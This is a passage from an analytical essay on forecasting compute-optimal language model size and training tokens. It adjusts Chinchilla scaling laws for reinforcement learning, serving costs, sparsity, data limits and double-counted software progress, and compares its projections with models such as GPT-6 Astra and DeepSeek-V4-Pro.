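where R is the cost of reinforcement learning divided by the cost of pre-training. With R = 1 and 6 × 10²³ FLOP of pre-training, the refitted law gives a base model of 28 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. That is nearly 130 tokens per parameter instead of 18.

The real shift may be smaller, because a weak model can waste much of its practice on failed attempts. A model that succeeds 1% of the time needs 100 attempts on average for one success, compared with ten for a model that succeeds 10% of the time. A larger base model that succeeds more often may therefore need to generate fewer tokens.

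R should measure chip time, because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, they give 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. If we take the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale, an operation in reinforcement learning takes about two to seven times as much chip time as one in pre-training.

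### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT models had grown steadily until 2025. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that they grew by about two orders of magnitude per generation, and that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue this trend. However, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5.

More pre-training compute was still improving benchmark scores. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow used eight Llama 3 models, which Meta released within eight months of one another, to estimate how scores rise with pre-training compute. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, scored at least as well as this trend predicted. But Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer, believes that OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from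 Anthropic.

Epoch AI argues that post-training a smaller model gave a better return than pre-training a larger one. It estimates that new post-training methods could match a given level of performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training with the new methods matches the performance that previously took $200 million and $2 million. The factor of ten is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks.

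According to Epoch AI, OpenAI didn't apply the same methods to GPT-4.5 because it would have taken too long. Post-training needs many experiments and carefully prepared tasks, and each experiment costs more with a larger model. OpenAI faced strong competition, especially from Anthropic in coding, so it scaled post-training on a smaller model as far as it could. Cheaper serving may have been another reason, though OpenAI could also have achieved that by distilling a larger model.

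The argument is plausible, but it relies on outside estimates of both models' compute. It also depends on what counts as training compute. If GPT-4.5 or another large model produced training text for GPT-5, some of that model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

Developers across the industry have made the same choice. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. If training compute had grown fivefold each year, it would have increased by a factor of 56 over that period. A forecaster who applies a scaling law to each year's largest training run may therefore be describing a model that isn't the best available.

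### The larger training run for GPT-6

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. That appears to have been right. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run so far, with more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). An OpenAI research executive said the company used these chips for pre-training (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*, Yicai).

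OpenAI has not published GPT-6 Astra's training compute in FLOP. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the training run at 90 to 120 days and $500 million to $1 billion, but doesn't name a source for the length. If the chips were Nvidia's Blackwell generation, with about 2.5 times the H100's 16-bit speed, 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would supply about 8 × 10²⁶ to 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP in that time. This is more than Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, which is slightly below Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶. It is also well below the 4 × 10²⁷ that Mertens and colleagues used for GPT-4.5, which is further evidence that their figure was too high.

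So the dip in training compute seems to have been temporary, but there is no evidence yet that the split between pre-training and post-training has returned to what it was. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without saying how compute was divided among them. Artificial Analysis notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the number of parameters either, so outsiders can't tell whether Astra has more or fewer tokens per parameter than GPT-5. The next run may be much larger. Infobae reports that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, expects it to use 400,000 chips, though he didn't give a date or length.

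### Response time and device memory

Users also care how fast a model answers, which depends on how quickly a chip can read the active parameters for each token. An H100 can read about 3.3 trillion bytes a second, so a dense model with 33 billion 8-bit parameters can write at most about 100 tokens a second on one chip. Using several chips raises the limit, but communication between them adds delays.

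A strict speed requirement therefore limits N, and the rest of the training budget has to go into tokens. With 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a 33-billion-parameter model trains on 3 trillion tokens, or about 92 per parameter. As calculated earlier, this wastes about a fifth of the compute, which may be worthwhile for faster answers. OpenAI charges twice the standard price for a mode in which Astra runs up to twice as fast, so some customers value speed.

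A smaller model doesn't always finish a task faster. In the GPQA example, the model with less training needs 14 times as many tokens, so even if it writes 3.3 times as fast, it takes over four times as long. OpenAI reports that, in simulations of computer tasks, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Separate attempts can run at the same time, so they add little delay. According to Infobae, on difficult tasks Astra has a main agent that gets several others to test different solutions in parallel.

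Memory sets a different limit, because a device has to hold all of a model's parameters. With 12 gigabytes free, a laptop can hold 24 billion parameters at 4 bits each, or 12 billion at 8 bits. Inactive parameters take up memory too, so the best model for such a device is likely to be less sparse than one for a data centre. Its developer can only use more compute by training on more tokens.

Training a small model on more tokens may not teach it rare skills. Huang and colleagues, cited by Ruiloba Portilla, found a critical size below which a model can't learn rare, complex tasks even with unlimited data, because common tasks take up its capacity. Even so, small models improve quickly. Epoch AI finds that open models that can run on a personal computer reach frontier capabilities in less than a year.

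### Compute spent on experiments

Final training runs take up only a small share of research and development compute. Denain and Wu estimated that share from spending at three companies. For the two Chinese companies, they used spending figures disclosed before their stock market listings.

| Company | Spending on research compute | Period | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
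| MiniMax | $141 million | Late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. The estimates are rough. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models, whose training compute is especially uncertain. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

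Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea but Z.ai's doesn't, so three companies are too few to settle the question.

Experiments that double or triple the cost of every model leave the best ratio of tokens to parameters unchanged. But some experiments, such as tests of post-training methods, run a model of nearly the final size, and their cost depends on N much more than on D. If these made up a tenth of OpenAI's spending outside final runs, they would take 9% of the research budget, almost as much as the final runs. In the balance condition for reinforcement learning, they would add about 0.9 to R and raise the best ratio from 18 tokens per parameter to nearly 120. The one-tenth is a guess, but the example shows how a company could have good reason to train a smaller model even if it had few users.

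## Combining the adjustments in a forecast

Each correction so far changed one thing in the same starting law, but a forecast has to apply several corrections at once. Some change the best model size in opposite directions, and others describe the same gain in different terms. The two-year forecast below illustrates how to handle these interactions, so its method matters more than its totals.

### Two years of growth from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

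The forecast starts from Grok 4, the largest training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, a run two years later uses 25 times as much, or 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If software progress (better algorithms and data) is 3 times a year, close to the historical estimate for loss, it adds another factor of 9 over the two years. At 10 times a year, Anson Ho's best guess, it adds a factor of 100.

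| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Excess loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| More compute only | 25× | 56% |
| Software progress of 3× a year | 225× | 38% |
| Software progress of 10× a year | 2,500× | 25% |

The last row is the least reliable, because Ho's figure includes post-training and relies largely on benchmark scores, which don't convert directly into loss.

To find the best model size, a forecaster should put the actual compute into the refitted Chinchilla law, not the effective compute:

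N_opt = 0.12 × (1.25 × 10²⁸/6)^0.513 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹³

D_opt = (1.25 × 10²⁸/6)/N_opt ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁴

The forecast is 12 trillion parameters and 170 trillion tokens, up from 2.3 trillion and 36 trillion at the start. Using the 225-fold increase in effective compute instead gives 37 trillion parameters and 500 trillion tokens, which would take nine times the compute budget to train. These larger figures are effective quantities, and the forecaster still has to divide them by g_N and g_D to get the actual parameter and token counts.

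This forecast is a very long extrapolation. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their law to models of up to about 16 billion parameters and runs of up to 500 billion tokens. A run at both limits would take only 5 × 10²² FLOP, so the forecast uses at least 250,000 times more compute than any run in the fit. If the exponent for model size is off by one standard error (0.02), the best ratio of tokens to parameters changes by a factor of about 1.5 between Chinchilla's budget and this one.

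Compute may also grow more slowly than fivefold a year. *Compute-intensive models*, a table from Epoch AI's database, lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025. By the rough estimate in the previous section, GPT-6 Astra used up to 1 × 10²⁷ FLOP about 18 months later, which is at most about twice as much. Fivefold annual growth would have given an elevenfold increase. The Astra estimate could be wrong, and another developer may have done a larger run without publishing its compute. If compute grows only fourfold in two years, the best dense model has 4.7 trillion parameters and 71 trillion tokens.

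### What each correction does to the split

The table starts from the dense model with 12 trillion parameters and changes one assumption at a time. Pre-training compute stays at 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP throughout.

| Change | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 trillion | 170 trillion | 14 |
| Ninefold software gain, all through g_D | 37 trillion | 56 trillion | 1.5 |
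| Ninefold software gain, all through g_N | 4.1 trillion | 500 trillion | 120 |
| 50 trillion unique tokens, one pass | 42 trillion | 50 trillion | 1.2 |
| 50 trillion unique tokens, repeated | 13 trillion | 155 trillion | 12 |
| Serving and reinforcement learning cost as much as pre-training | 4.6 trillion | 460 trillion | 100 |
| As sparse as DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.8 trillion active, 57 trillion total | 1,180 trillion | 673 active, 21 total |

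**Software.** If g_N and g_D both triple, their effects on the split nearly cancel, and the best model still has about 12 trillion parameters. Assuming that both triple seems safest, because either extreme implies a huge change in the ratio, which nobody has observed.

The forecast assumes 50 trillion tokens of text, about 50% more than DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, the developer makes about three passes over them and ends with an excess loss only 1% higher than with unlimited text. Under the compute-data law, repetition has almost no value at this scale. If that is right, a single pass is best, the model is three times as large, and the excess loss is 10% higher.

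Serving the model would take as much compute as pre-training if it processed about 1,400 trillion tokens, roughly two weeks of the traffic Google claims across all its products. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* estimates that frontier models are overtrained by up to 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. With this compute budget, a dense model trained at 100 times the Chinchilla ratio would have 1.2 trillion parameters and need 1,700 trillion tokens, nearly six times the estimated stock of public text.

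**Sparsity.** The last row keeps DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratios, and its dataset is about four times the size of the stock of text. Repeating text may not make up the difference. Tramel (2026) writes in *Synthetic data powering pretraining* that the data sparse models need grows with their total parameters, and that practitioners find more than about two passes over the data even more harmful for sparse models than for dense ones.

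Several of these corrections can apply together. Suppose the developer uses half the compute for reinforcement learning, leaving 6.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training. If we ignore the compute needed for serving, the balance condition for a dense model gives 3.2 trillion parameters and 325 trillion tokens, slightly more text than the central estimate of the stock. Capping the data at 300 trillion tokens raises the model size to 3.5 trillion parameters, or 86 tokens per parameter.

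A sparse model would benefit from still more text, so the cap applies to it too. At that point, the budget formula alone sets the active size:

N_act = C/(6D) = 6.25 × 10²⁷/(6 × 3 × 10¹⁴) = 3.5 trillion

No single developer is likely to have all the world's usable text. If a developer had 100 trillion tokens, including repeats and synthetic text, the model would have 10 trillion active parameters.

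### Counting each gain once

The earlier comparison of nanochat with GPT-2 shows how a forecaster can count a gain twice. Nanochat's creator, Andrej Karpathy, says OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours. By January 2026, nanochat could beat GPT-2's score after 3.04 hours of training on eight H100s. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's conclusion that the training cost has fallen 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

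This is a fall in cost, so it includes the effect of cheaper chips, which the forecast above already counts in C. The table gives the guessed breakdown from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, and adds where each factor belongs in a forecast.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Place in the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | Compute, through chip performance per dollar |
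| Engineering for specific hardware | 2.5× | Compute, through utilisation |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | Software progress |
| Better data | 8× | Software progress |

On this split, software progress accounts for only a factor of 5 × 8 = 40 out of the 600, or 1.7 times a year. A forecaster who used 2.5 times a year instead, on top of the fivefold growth in compute, would overstate effective compute by a factor of 2.2 after two years.

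Byrnes presents the split as a rough plausibility check, but parts of it can be tested, including the factor of 6 for hardware. According to Synced (2019), OpenAI used 256 TPU v3 cores at $256 an hour in total. A TPU v3 chip has two cores, so Karpathy's "32 chips" were probably 32 eight-core devices, or 128 chips. Each chip can perform at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so a dollar bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ operations at peak speed in 2019. In the nanochat run, a dollar bought about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, five to six times as many, so Byrnes's factor looks about right.

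The other factors depend on the uncertain amount of compute used to train GPT-2. Thomas (2026), in *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, estimates that GPT-2's training text came to about 10 billion tokens, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes OpenAI made over it. The nanochat run took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. If algorithms and data cut the compute by a factor of 40, GPT-2 took 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which implies about 17 passes and a utilisation of 17%.

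That is possible, but utilisation may have been higher. At 35%, GPT-2 would have taken about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, so algorithms and data would have saved a factor of about 80, and engineering only 1.3. In support of a higher figure, a commenter on Byrnes's post notes that TPUs are known for much higher utilisation than modern GPUs.

Byrnes's factors for algorithms and data are close to those measured in the experiment on Dwarkesh Patel's website. But the joint gain in that experiment was only a third of the product of the two separate gains. If the same overlap applied to nanochat, algorithms and data together would have saved less than Byrnes's factor of 40.

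The record table in *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025) is a more direct test of the effect of better data. In March 2026, an entry that lists only a change of dataset, to Nvidia's ClimbMix, cut the training time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Better data therefore made training about 1.4 times as fast, even though the previous dataset was already carefully selected. It also cut the cost from $73 to $48, so the 600-fold figure is now closer to 900.

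Algorithms and engineering can bring much faster gains in some settings. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a set loss as fast as possible. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors cut the training time on a fixed dataset from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. This is a 31-fold gain in under two years, compared with the 12.5-fold gain that Byrnes's guesses imply for algorithms and engineering over seven years. However, METR warns that what works at this size is probably very different from what matters above 100 billion parameters. Byrnes also expects engineering gains to be large for an early, careless version of a program and to reach a limit later.

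A forecaster can also count a gain in utilisation twice. In Byrnes's example, a company buys more chips, and the extra communication lowers its utilisation from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilisation back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but a forecast that assumes constant utilisation already includes it.

Byrnes suspects that similar double counting inflates Dario Amodei's guess of about a 4-fold improvement per year. Amodei contrasted that guess with an older estimate of 1.68-fold per year, which he said left out efficiency and hardware. If his newer figure includes better chips, dividing it by the 1.49-fold yearly improvement in chip performance per dollar leaves about 2.7-fold per year. Over two years, the improvement would then be about 7-fold instead of 16-fold.

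### How the drivers affect one another

Multiplying growth in compute by software progress assumes that they are independent, but better methods can also lead to more compute being used. They lower the cost of a given level of performance, which can make a larger training run worth paying for, and they can make that run technically possible. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* argues that many changes to model design since 2019 helped mainly by making large runs possible, because they kept training stable or within memory limits. The growth of C therefore already includes some of the value of better algorithms. If algorithmic progress slowed sharply, compute would probably grow more slowly too.

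Gains that depend on scale, by contrast, continue only if compute keeps growing. Under the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, a 25-fold increase in compute makes the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM 2.9 times larger, without any new idea. The refitted Chinchilla law already includes this gain. If the historical rate of 3 times a year also includes it, the ninefold software gain must be divided by 2.9 to avoid counting it twice, which leaves a factor of 3.1. Effective compute then grows 78-fold over the two years instead of 225-fold, and excess loss falls to 46% of its starting value instead of 38%.

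It's unclear whether the historical estimate contains this error. Another commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that the estimate's data include many models trained after 2018 with different amounts of compute, which should help separate the effects of time and scale. But later models also tend to use more compute, so the commenter considers the results very noisy.

Filtering for better data reduces both the number of tokens a model needs and the number available. Suppose a filter makes each remaining token as useful as nine old ones and discards 90% of the text. If the whole gain comes through g_D, the best dataset for the forecast run shrinks from 170 trillion tokens to 56 trillion. The stock shrinks from 300 trillion to 30 trillion, so a developer who had enough text no longer does. A filter relieves a shortage only if g_D multiplied by the share of text it keeps is greater than 1, and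 in this example the product is 0.9.

Data and algorithms can also depend on each other. Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that reinforcement learning began to work partly because better data had made models good enough to earn some reward on their first attempts. A reader of Byrnes's post argues the converse, that the tasks written for reinforcement learning would be useless without the algorithm. A gain that needs both can't be divided between them, so a forecaster should count it once.

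### Comparing the 2022 projections with models since built

Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 paper included a table of optimal training budgets and token counts for models of up to 10 trillion parameters. The largest model takes 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 216 trillion tokens, close to the dense model in the forecast above. The projections for smaller budgets can now be compared with real models. The projected figures below interpolate between rows of that table.

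| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Projected parameters | Actual parameters | Projected tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 160 billion | 37 billion active, 671 billion total | 3.4 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Llama 3-70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 220 billion | 70 billion | 4.7 trillion | 15 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 280 billion | 49 billion active, 1.6 trillion total | 5.8 trillion | 33 trillion |
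| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 550 billion | 405 billion | 12 trillion | 16 trillion |

The projection is closest for Llama 3.1-405B, a very large dense model. All four models trained on more text than projected, by factors of 1.4 to 5.7, and the two sparse models have four to six times as many total parameters as projected. The law applies to dense models built for the lowest loss at a given amount of training compute, and developers went on to build sparse models for heavy use, so these differences don't show that the law predicts loss badly.

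Extrapolating past model sizes would have produced a much worse forecast. In December 2024, Erdil calculated that the earlier trend implied frontier models would have nearly 10 trillion parameters by then, 25 to 50 times his estimates of their actual sizes.

A forecast can also fail because compute doesn't grow as expected. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* claims that OpenAI used a single base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that all its gains over 18 months therefore came from post-training. Fivefold yearly growth over that period would have implied 11 times the pre-training compute and a model 3.4 times as large. The claim comes from an industry newsletter and deserves caution, but it fits Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5.

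### Which inputs matter most

The next table varies one input at a time. It starts from the dense forecast with software progress of 3× per year, divided evenly between g_N and g_D.

| Input | Range | Best model size | Excess loss, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute | 4 to 6 times a year | 10 to 15 trillion | 41% to 36% |
| Rate of software progress | 2 to 50 times a year | 12 to 13 trillion | 44% to 14% |
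| Split of the software gain | All g_N to all g_D | 4 to 37 trillion | 38% |
| Coefficients of the law | Published in 2022 or refitted | 4 to 12 trillion | 43% or 38% |
| Cost of serving and reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Equal to none | 5 to 12 trillion | 40% to 38% |

The rate of software progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty about performance. It hardly affects the best model size if the gain is split evenly, but that size can vary ninefold depending on how the gain is split. If software progress were 10 times a year, the best size would range from 1.3 trillion to 130 trillion parameters.

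Sparsity doesn't fit in the table because it changes what "size" means. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 33 times as many total parameters as active ones, so a forecast of model size is of little use unless it specifies which count it refers to. For the number of tokens, the main uncertainties are how much text a developer can obtain and how much repeating that text helps.

Growth in compute could be a larger source of error than Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6 times a year implies. That interval describes the average since 2020, and the gap between Grok 3 and GPT-6 Astra suggests that growth over the next two years could fall well outside it.

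A developer can remove some of this uncertainty by refitting the law with its current training recipe and text, at several model sizes and compute budgets. The new coefficients would reflect all software progress so far, including its effect on the best ratio, so the forecaster would have to guess only future changes.
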